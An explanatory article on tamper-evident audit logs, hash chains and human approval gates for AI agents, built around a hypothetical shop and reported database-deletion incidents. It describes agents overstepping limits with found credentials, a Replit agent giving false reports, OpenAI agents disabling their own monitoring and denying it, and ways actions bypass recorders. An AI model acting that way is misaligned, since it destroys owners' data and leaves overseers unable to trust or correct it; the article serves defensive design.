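# Tamper-evident audit logs and human approval of irreversible actions in AI agents

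## What agents do, and why logs and approvals are used

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents write and run code, query databases, send email, move money and change access permissions. They can issue many actions a minute, often while nobody is watching, and some of those actions are irreversible, meaning roughly that nobody at hand can restore the earlier state. Organisations that use agents therefore rely on two safeguards. An audit log is a lasting record of what the agent did, kept so that other people can check it later. An approval gate holds an action until a reviewer allows or refuses it. Engineers try to make the log tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it can detect a later change, and to place the gate where the agent cannot bypass it.

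### From proposal to effect

A hypothetical online shop that sells kitchen goods has an agent that can read orders, issue refunds, email customers and run commands on the shop's database. For each of these actions, the shop's developers have given the model a tool, which is a function with a name and a list of arguments.

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked. The harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to everything else, puts this message into the model's input with the list of tools. The model outputs text, part of which follows a fixed format that the harness recognises as a tool call, a request to run a named tool with given arguments. The first call is to read order 4417. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result (one kettle, $38, delivered Tuesday) to the model's input. The model then outputs a second call, to refund $38 on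 the order.

So far the model has only produced a few dozen characters, and no money moves until the harness acts on them. To carry out the refund, the harness sends a request to the shop's payment company and attaches a credential, a secret string that proves the request comes from the shop. Developers usually call it a token or a key. The payment company checks that the credential is valid and that its scope, the set of actions it permits, covers refunds. Then it moves the money and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes back to the model.

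The payment company can't tell whether a person, a script or a language model proposed the refund. It relies only on the credential, so the credential sets the outer limit on what the agent can do. The list of tools is a weaker limit because some tools are very general. The shop's order-reading tool can only read orders, but its database tool accepts any command, so it can count last week's sales or delete the whole table of orders. An agent with a command line can also read files and use any credentials they contain.

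Both safeguards belong between the moment an agent proposes a call and the moment the call takes effect, when software can record the call or hold it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative. File reads and other calls that cannot change anything run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. A separate model judges the rest, including command-line instructions and web requests, before they run.

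### Three deletions

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. A day later the founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found another token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The command deleted a volume, in effect a disk in the cloud, in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup that Crane could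 use was three months old. The next morning people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned the company it could also delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied four days after the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says that tokens could be limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The PocketOS token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

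So both sides accept that the token could do far more than its purpose required. Crane also seems to be partly right about scopes. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list are limited in where they work. Only a further route, meant for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, offers finer permissions. Going by that list, a token that could change a production system's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

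Crane announced within three days of the deletion that the data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had kept off-site copies in case of disaster, which Crane did not know about when he was writing his post. Other customers could hardly have counted on such a recovery. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told someone who had deleted the wrong production volume on 13 April that the same command deletes permanently and without a grace period. Recovery also has a further limit. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on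 production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone replied that losing a whole volume, for which Railway had a snapshot, is a very different scenario from running a destructive command inside a database, as the invented shop's agent does.

In the PocketOS case, a log of tool calls would have recorded the agent opening the unrelated file, taking the token and sending the command, with the time of each. Crane had at least part of this record, since his post reproduces the command, but a log could not restore the lost bookings. An approval gate on the deletion would have given a person the chance to refuse, and anyone who knew that the task concerned the test system had good reason to. The gate would have had to cover the route the agent used. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where Abdelwahab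 confirms that deletion was immediate. (Railway has since extended the delay to that route.) A gate on a tool called "delete database" would also have missed the command, because the agent sent it as a general web request.

The evidence for the Claude Code deletion of September 2026 is thinner. It comes from one developer's Reddit post, which was already gone from the site when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, points out that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project. An existing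 script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to another location on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. The script followed these links and deleted the files they led to. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and, by the developer's estimate, 48,218 belonged to the live project. It also damaged the folder where the version-control program Git stores the project's history, and the developer had no current copy on another machine. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the file history is unrecoverable.

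The clean-up script kept a log, which is the source of the 55,550 figure and how the developer learned how much the script had deleted. The log was fragile, because a script that followed a link into the live project could as easily have followed one into the folder that held its own records. Whether human approval would have prevented the deletion depends largely on what the reviewer would have seen. Deleting the old mirror was part of the job, and a careful person would probably have approved a request to do that. A request with a file count made by following the links would have given the reviewer a reason to stop, since it would have listed 55,550 files when about 7,300 were due to be deleted.

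An older case, from July 2025, shows the difference between a gate and an instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent of Replit, a browser-based programming platform. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr's published account, repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one directive: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." These instructions were only text in the model's input, and no software enforced them. The agent's development sessions also ran on the same database as the live app. An approval gate enforces the same rule in the harness, which holds the command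 until a person approves it, whatever text the model produces.

Lemkin also got his data back, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually, and that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent had been unreliable before the deletion too. According to TechTarget, Lemkin complained the previous day about fake data, fake reports and a false account of a software test. A log written by the harness would have shown which commands and tests ran and what they returned, without anyone having to ask the agent. Lemkin would still have had to find out by trying whether a rollback was possible, because that depended on how Replit's platform worked.

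### Why agents do damage

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is overreach, where the agent works towards what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and one that tried to restructure a production database. The shop's agent would overreach if a customer asked about one late parcel and it refunded every order in the same delivery van. Overreach is hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. The PocketOS deletion closely fits this description, including the agent's use of a credential it happened to find.

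In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. When a user at Anthropic said "cancel my job", an agent picked the job on the cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. The 614 junctions case was also an honest mistake, as was part of the PocketOS case if the agent did take the volume for a test volume, as it stated afterwards. More capable models still make such errors. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that a newer model had mistaken a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

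Outsiders can also cause harm through the web pages, files and messages an agent reads, because this text enters the same input as its owner's instructions. A customer of the shop could add a line to a complaint telling the agent to email the full customer list to some address, and the model might produce the call to send it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. As far as anyone has reported, none of the three deletions involved it.

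Finally, a model might pursue goals of its own. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. That statement does not cover later models.

The cause makes little difference to an approval gate, since an unauthorised $4,000 refund does the same harm in all four cases. Anthropic likewise treats blocking the action as the defence in each. The cause matters a great deal for a log, because an agent that has merely made a mistake has no reason to tamper with its log, while one following a stranger's instructions or pursuing its own aims may. An overreaching agent could also switch logging off just because it interfered with the task. Anthropic's default rules for its automated reviewer accordingly block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions.

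### What each safeguard leaves undone

A log does not prevent or reverse an action by itself. If the shop's agent deletes the table of orders, a good log gives the owner the exact command, the message that led to it and the credential the harness used. The owner can use these to repair the damage faster, answer a customer who disputes a refund and fix the cause.

The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for such a record. Crane's post gives much space to what it calls the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken, and presents it as the agent's written testimony. But a model produces such text after the event, when someone asks for it, and the text may be wrong about what happened and why. Lemkin's agent, for example, apologized to him and also made a false statement about his backups.

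An approval step can stop the deletion, but it leaves no evidence unless something records the decision. Suppose the shop's manager approves a refund of $900, and half a year later an accountant asks who allowed it. Without a log entry, the accountant has to rely on the manager's memory, and the manager may have seen a different amount on the screen from the one the payment company received. A useful entry therefore records the request as the reviewer saw it, the answer, the reviewer's identity and the time, and links them to the call that then ran. Such entries also let the owner check whether the manager was still reading the requests, since attention tends to fall as they pile up.

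How far anyone can rely on such a log depends on its integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the logging software wrote them. Completeness means that every action in scope has an entry. Engineers have good tools for protecting integrity, above all the hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one, but a hash chain can't ensure that every action is logged. If the shop's agent found the payment company's token in a settings file and sent a refund through its own script, the refund would be missing from the refund tool's log, yet the log would still pass every check for tampering.

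## Where the log is written and what each record holds

A log can contain only the actions that pass through the point where its recording software runs. When the shop's agent sent a refund through its own script, the refund tool's log missed it, although the payment company still has a record. Where engineers place the recording software therefore determines who can interfere with the log and much of what it can later prove.

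### A recorder the agent cannot reach

Operating system designers worked on a similar problem. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks programs' attempts to use files, devices or other programs. He set three conditions: no program may bypass the monitor, no program may alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody could be sure that the first two conditions held.

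Software that writes an audit log has an easier job because it only records actions and never has to refuse them, but the same conditions apply. For agents, the hardest condition to meet is protecting the recorder from change. If the kitchen shop keeps its log as a table in the orders database, the agent can delete the log with the same tool it uses to count last week's sales. The agent can also delete a log file on its own machine if it has a command line and its commands run under the account that owns the file.

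The shop's developers therefore first need to list every credential the agent could get hold of, including any in stray files like the one the PocketOS agent found, and check that none can be used to delete entries, stop the logging service or change its settings. The logging service should run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and whatever sends it entries should be able to add new ones but not change old ones.

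*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the software that runs it to the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to everything else. The paper examines four popular agents of the same type as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. A log recorder running with those privileges would be just as vulnerable, because anyone who took over the text-processing code would be able to change the log.

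The agents themselves can also threaten the log. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be benign and the agents merely too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. For the design of a log, the explanation matters less than the fact that the agents were able to weaken the monitoring.

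### The harness and the gateway

The harness is the easiest place to record, because every tool call passes through it. It also has the most context: the customer's message, the model's output, the arguments of each call, the result and any approval. Its log can therefore show both that the agent refunded $38 and why. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run, rates this position highest for context and low for delay.

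*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports the time and storage used by a recorder of about 1,500 lines of Python. In a test on 10,000 artificial events, the recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to log each event with tamper protection, compared with 20 microseconds for plain text logging. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. At that size, a shop whose agent takes 10,000 actions a day would store about five megabytes daily.

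The harness records the command it hands over, but not what that command then does. If the agent runs a script, the harness records one command, even if the script deletes 55,550 files, as the clean-up script in the junctions case did. Errico adds that a harness's log will miss tools that someone connects later without the recording code, and that developers have to maintain that code as the agent framework changes. A harness is also a large program under constant development, so it does badly on Anderson's condition about size. With hosted agents such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the harness belongs to the vendor, and the customer gets only the records that the vendor chooses to export.

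A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools. The agent sends each call to the gateway, which records it and passes it on. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that describes each tool's arguments in a fixed format, so the gateway can record a call as "refund, order 4417, $38". The gateway can run on its own machine and hold the payment company's token, so that the agent never has it. Developers only need to change the address to which the agent sends its calls.

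The gateway has no copy of the customer's message unless the harness passes it on. More seriously, it doesn't record anything that bypasses it, including direct web requests (which is how the PocketOS deletion happened), direct database connections, local file access and command-line use. To close this gap, engineers have to configure the network so that the agent's machine can connect only to the gateway.

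Each call also takes slightly longer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for intercepting an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it. Few users would notice this delay, because a language model takes much longer to produce the call. A gateway failure is a bigger problem, because every tool behind the gateway stops working too.

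### The operating-system kernel

Ordinary programs must go through the kernel to use the disk or the network, by making requests known as system calls. There are system calls to open a file, start another program, open a network connection and write data to it. A recorder in the kernel therefore captures what a script does as well as what the harness does.

On Linux, engineers can build such a recorder with eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to chosen events. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will use only memory it is allowed to use. The kernel then runs the program each time the event occurs, and the program sends a record of the event to ordinary logging software.

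Errico rates this position the hardest to bypass. An agent would have to break into the kernel or get its work done on another machine. The rating depends on the agent not having administrator rights, since an administrator who can load a recorder can also remove it.

Kernel records make it hard to tell what the agent was doing. When the shop's agent emails a customer, the harness records a call to a tool named "send email", with the recipient and the text. The kernel records only that a process opened a connection to an address and wrote about 1,900 bytes to it, which are normally encrypted. A refund, a web search and the theft of the customer list could all produce the same two system calls. Errico therefore does not accept a kernel monitor alone as meeting the AARM specification. Such a monitor can enforce a flat ban on certain files or addresses, but it cannot determine whether an action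 fits what the user asked for.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records system calls along with the text that passes between the agent and its model, to help explain those calls. The software copies the text before encryption or after decryption. It links each model reply to later system events by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether a file name or command from the reply appears in the system call. A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious behavior. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a programming agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. The test covered a single attack that the researchers staged themselves, and the paper reports no false-alarm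 rate.

Two of the three clues fail when there is a delay. For example, an agent can add a job to the system's scheduler, which runs it an hour later in a process that does not descend from the agent. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) number each exchange with the model and attach that number to every process, file and connection the exchange affects. A program that later opens one of those files inherits the number. In their two test cases, the numbers linked a delayed action to the exchange that caused it. The risk is that the numbers spread too widely, so that unrelated activity seems to come from one prompt. Bao and colleagues set rules to limit this but have not measured how often their links are wrong or missing.

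*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files in a similar way but leaves out the model's messages. It can show that a file came from the agent's work, but not which request led to it. It also tends to record too many links, because it treats a parent process as influenced by every child process that ends.

All three tools slow the machine only a little. The overhead was 0.4% to 4.9% for AgentSight on three programming tasks, 4.5% to 8.0% for AgentLoupe on three similar tasks, and 0.2% to 3.5% for Agent-Warden. Small differences between these figures mean little, because the AgentSight team ran each task only three times and the AgentLoupe team only five, and a model's working time varies from run to run. In one of Bao and colleagues' comparisons, the task finished slightly faster with partial recording than with none.

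### The receiving system

The remaining place to record an action is the system that carries it out, such as the shop's mail server, its database or the payment company. That system records the action whichever route the agent takes. Every refund goes through the payment company, for example, so its records would include one made by the agent's own script, with the amount in dollars and the token that authorised it. The agent cannot reach these records unless its credential for the service also gives access to the service's log. Databases need particular care, since an administrator's credential often lets its holder switch off auditing as well as delete tables.

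A receiving system usually has no record of why the agent acted. The payment company never gets the customer's complaint, and if the shop's staff and its agent use the same token, the company cannot tell which of them sent the refund. Giving the agent its own token easily fixes this second problem. Actions on local files have no outside receiver to log them. The shop also has to collect these logs from each company separately, in whatever format the company uses and before it deletes them.

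*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to join such logs. The user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, and every request carries a shared identifier so that an auditor can later put the records in order. In the paper's example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The traveller's own log cannot show which of the three agents was at fault, and a refund claim may depend on that.

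Agents that work together also influence each other through messages and shared memory. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handoffs between agents. Entries in each stream are numbered in sequence, so a missing entry leaves a gap that others can notice. Neither this design nor Kühlewind and Birkholz's comes with measurements.

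The table shows what each place would record if the shop's agent refunded $38 through the refund tool, and if it used its own script instead.

| Place | Refund through the tool | Refund through the agent's own script |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The customer's message; a call to the refund tool for order 4417, $38.00; the result | One command that starts a script |
| Gateway | A call to the refund tool for order 4417, $38.00; the result | Nothing |
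| Kernel | A process connects to an outside address and writes 1,140 encrypted bytes | A script starts, connects to the same address and writes 1,140 encrypted bytes |
| Payment company | Refund of $38.00 on payment 88213, with the token used | Refund of $38.00 on payment 88213, with the token used |

### Comparing the harness's record with an outside one

Many agents have only the harness's log. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework. The model found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the framework itself writes. A model from a second company also found none, though it gave one framework partial credit. The study's human annotators did not check this question.

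The researchers then tested whether such a log reveals when the harness has written something false. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent. In 14 runs the log omitted a reply the model had given, and in another 14 it contained a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs, but a second log kept outside the harness revealed the discrepancy each time.

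The hash chain could not have scored higher, because nobody changed these logs after the harness wrote them. The outside log's score is more informative. Separate software produced that log by recording the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that started on the machine, and the files that changed there. A program then compared the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as an invention or an alteration.

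Catching errors in runs the team had prepared itself was an easy test, and the team went on to harder ones. It fixed every comparison rule in advance, made 84 new runs with another company's model, and altered one item in each of 66 copies of the records. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. In an earlier trial, it had found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Those false alarms fell to one only after the team looked at the same records and added exceptions. The team also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to get invented entries past them. Against the original rules, the model succeeded 35 times over two rounds. A one-line correction made after the first round stopped all 50 attempts in the second.

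The outside log also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's logs in 19 of 28 runs, although the logs looked complete.

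Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second one. Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered records and their 115 originals to three language models and to human annotators. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. The annotators, by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

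The outside log also helped because it recorded processes on the machine as well as the model's traffic. In some runs the model received a false test result, so the false result appeared in the traffic record too. In all 11 runs with a failed test to hide, the process record still showed the failure.

The study covers five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, and an agent that works for days might produce more unusual records. The researchers also had to block other routes to the network, so in the 84 runs the harness could connect only through the recording software, and no other connection succeeded. They assumed that whoever runs the outside log is honest. As a partial remedy where that is in doubt, they compared the log with the model provider's own copies of each exchange, and all 708 copies from those runs matched exactly. Storage was the main overhead, since the outside log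 took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. The team puts the necessary minimum at 1.08 times.

### What a record should contain

An entry that reads "refund tool called, 10:42" could pass all these comparisons and still be useless to the shop's accountant. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry eight fields, covering an action from the model's proposal to its result. The table applies them to the refund for the cracked kettle. Above the eight fields, the entry would have its number (20518), the time (12 November 2026, 10:42:07), the name of the recorder and a fingerprint of entry 20517.

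| Field | What it holds | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Refund tool; order 4417; $38.00; "kettle arrived cracked" |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the call, their version and the verdict | Refund rules, version 12: up to $100 and no more than the customer paid; allowed |
| Human approval | Whether a person approved, who, when, and what the request showed | Not required under version 12 |
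| Execution | The command or request as the software sent it | Refund of 3,800 cents on payment 88213, with the support agent's own token |
| Effects | What changed or came back | Accepted as refund 50177; $38.00 to the original card |
| Context provenance | The material the agent had read, with fingerprints, and whether this was a test or live system | Customer's message of 10:41, fingerprint 3be9…; order lookup in entry 20517; live system |
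| Code provenance | Versions of the agent software, its tools and any add-ons | Harness 4.2.1; refund tool 1.9; no add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None; the customer's message started the task |

Recording the amount three times helps locate errors. If the model had proposed $38.00 and the payment company had received a request for $3,800, the entry would show that the error occurred between the proposal and the request, probably in the tool's handling of cents. The approval field is set to "not required" rather than left blank, because a blank could also mean that someone approved the refund and the software failed to record it. The execution field identifies the token but doesn't contain it, because a log full of working credentials would itself be dangerous. The effects are known only after the action, so a system that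 writes its record before acting has to split this entry in two.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act. Its form changes between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property questions, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Its value as evidence is also uncertain. Sardianos and colleagues point to research in which models' stated reasons did not match what had determined their behaviour. Their design records such statements but never treats them as evidence of what caused an action. It would treat the PocketOS agent's "confession" the same way.

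Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in an artificial log and looked for the entry where a safety rule had checked the harmful command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them correct. A search on the policy field returned only that entry. The researchers chose both the questions and the rather weak plain log, so the gap would probably be smaller against a good commercial logging product.

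Whether these fields are enough depends on what an auditor will ask. Nian and colleagues break an auditor's task into five questions and define a property of the log for each.

- Action recoverability: what happened? An entry that a refund took place, without its amount, does not allow anyone to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage: in what context? If a rule blocked a $900 refund and the agent then sent two of $450, the log needs the blocked attempt as well.
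- Policy checkability: did the action comply with the rules, and can someone work that out from the log?
- Responsibility attribution: who or what was responsible, along the whole chain from the user through the agents to the tool?
- Evidence integrity: can the auditor trust that nobody has changed the log?

Each can fail while the others hold, though the first four are worth little without the last.

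A short proof about policy checkability shows that some rules can't be decided from a given log. If a field needed to decide a rule is missing from every entry that could help decide it, the rule's result is "undecidable" from that log, rather than "complied" or "violated".

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, and its log records the amount of each refund but has no field for the approver. The accountant cannot tell from the log whether a manager approved the $900 refund, and logging a million more events in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it means the shop should write down its rules first and derive the fields from them, because nobody can add a missing field to last year's entries.

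### Record-keeping law and draft standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its own control.

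High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The kitchen shop's refund agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, though tax and payment rules may require the shop to keep records of refunds. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act does not prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection for the logs of high-risk systems.

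The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses on its main list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report from July 2026, advises readers to check the dates and any deferral in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

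Janssen also argues that a log can satisfy part of the recording duty without recording enough to settle a legal question. For example, Article 14 requires human oversight, so it matters whether a person could have stepped in. A log that records only that the action ran doesn't establish whether anyone had the authority to stop it at that moment, or how many seconds they had. Similarly, an entry for a sent email doesn't establish whether protected data left the company unless it also records what kind of data the email contained and whether the address was outside the company. The argument resembles Nian and colleagues' proposition, applied to legal categories. Janssen plans to test it on panels of experts and has no results yet.

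There is no settled standard for the format of an agent's log. Several proposals are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but they are Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed. The IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. One is Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, in a version that lapses in March 2027. The May version of *AGTP-LOG* (2026) has the log's operator sign each entry with a key that the agent does not hold, so the agent cannot forge entries. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), on records of agents' conversations, was due to lapse in August.

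The most detailed proposal for individual entries comes from Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*. The first version, from March, has eleven compulsory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and a fingerprint of the previous entry. The revision of August adds a twelfth, which states whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. In that revision Sharif also takes up the question of who writes the log. Agents with little or no verified identity may record themselves, with a declaration that they do so. For the others a separate component, such as a gateway, should do it, though the draft only recommends this. It also recommends that high-risk systems keep logs for twelve months, twice the Act's minimum. (The draft attributes that minimum to Article 12, but it stands in Articles 19 and 26(6).)

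To protect privacy, Sharif requires the log to hold fingerprints of inputs and outputs and forbids the raw data. On a strict reading, the shop's entry would then contain a fingerprint of "order 4417, $38.00" and not the amount. If someone produces the original request, the accountant can check it against the fingerprint. But nobody could tell from the log alone whether a refund was above $500, so the shop's approval rule would be undecidable in the sense that Nian and colleagues describe. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing the full content separately and encrypting each entry with a different key, so that the shop can open the three entries an auditor asks about and keep the rest closed.

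## How changes to a log are detected

Even a log with all the right fields is useful only if its entries stay as the recorder wrote them. A member of the shop's staff who approved a $900 refund for a friend might later want to change the entry to $90, or an agent clearing disk space might delete last month's file. Engineers can put the log in locked storage, where the storage company refuses requests to change or delete it until a set date. They can also build the log so that anyone who checks it will notice a change, because the altered log will no longer match a fingerprint that somebody else holds. Vendors call both kinds of log "immutable", although people can still alter the second kind.

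### Storage that refuses changes

Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries. Preventing it requires hardware, such as a recordable CD, a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record of an attack.

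Cloud companies now offer write-once storage as a setting. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes Amazon's version, in which the customer chooses how long a stored file must stay unchanged. In compliance mode, the stricter of its two modes, no user can overwrite or delete the file during that period, including the root user, who otherwise controls everything in the account. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the period, though a user with the right permission can extend it. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole AWS account, so the shop should keep its log in a separate account and never store that account's credentials on the agent's machine.

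The other mode, governance mode, lets users with a special permission lift the lock by adding a header to their request. AWS's web console adds that header by default, so if an administrator with the permission clicks "delete", the deletion goes through. An agent that found the administrator's credential could do the same.

Compliance mode locks only one version of a file, so people can still store a newer version under the same name. If someone uploads a doctored log this way, an accountant who downloads the file by name will get the doctored one and has to go through the earlier versions to find the original. A delete request that names no version returns a success code, but AWS only adds a delete marker and keeps the locked version. The lock takes effect when the file arrives, so entries still waiting on the agent's machine have no protection.

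This is often enough for the shop's own purposes. But a customer in a dispute with the shop has to trust that the shop turned on compliance mode before the disputed entries arrived, and that the storage company enforces it.

### The hash chain

A log that reveals changes relies on a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, the most common one, turns any input, from a single word to a whole database, into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, or to construct an input that gives a chosen output, so the output can serve as the input's fingerprint.

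The function works on bytes and takes no account of meaning, so "38.0" and "38.00" have different fingerprints. Two programs may also write the same fields in a different order. The recorder therefore needs a fixed encoding, in which equal entries always produce equal bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a compact binary format for this, because the text format JSON leaves more room for differences in numbers, field order and accented characters. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses a standardised form of JSON that removes those differences. Shaw's paper tests a service that allows or refuses agents' tool calls and adds each decision to a chain by this rule:

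hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the encoded entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the entry before it, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint depends on every entry up to that point.

The table shows four entries from the kitchen shop, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters. The last column shows what the fingerprints would be if someone changed the refund in entry 2 from $900 to $90.

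| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, read order 4398 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:03, refund $900.00 on order 4398 | a94f | 3d07 |
| 3 | 09:04, email the customer about the refund | 12b8 | e65a |
| 4 | 09:20, read order 4402 | 5be2 | c610 |

If the employee changes only the amount, a checker computes the fingerprint 3d07 for entry 2, which doesn't match the stored a94f. If the employee also replaces a94f with 3d07, entry 2 passes the check but entry 3 fails, because the recorder computed entry 3's fingerprint, 12b8, from a94f. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 causes the same kind of mismatch.

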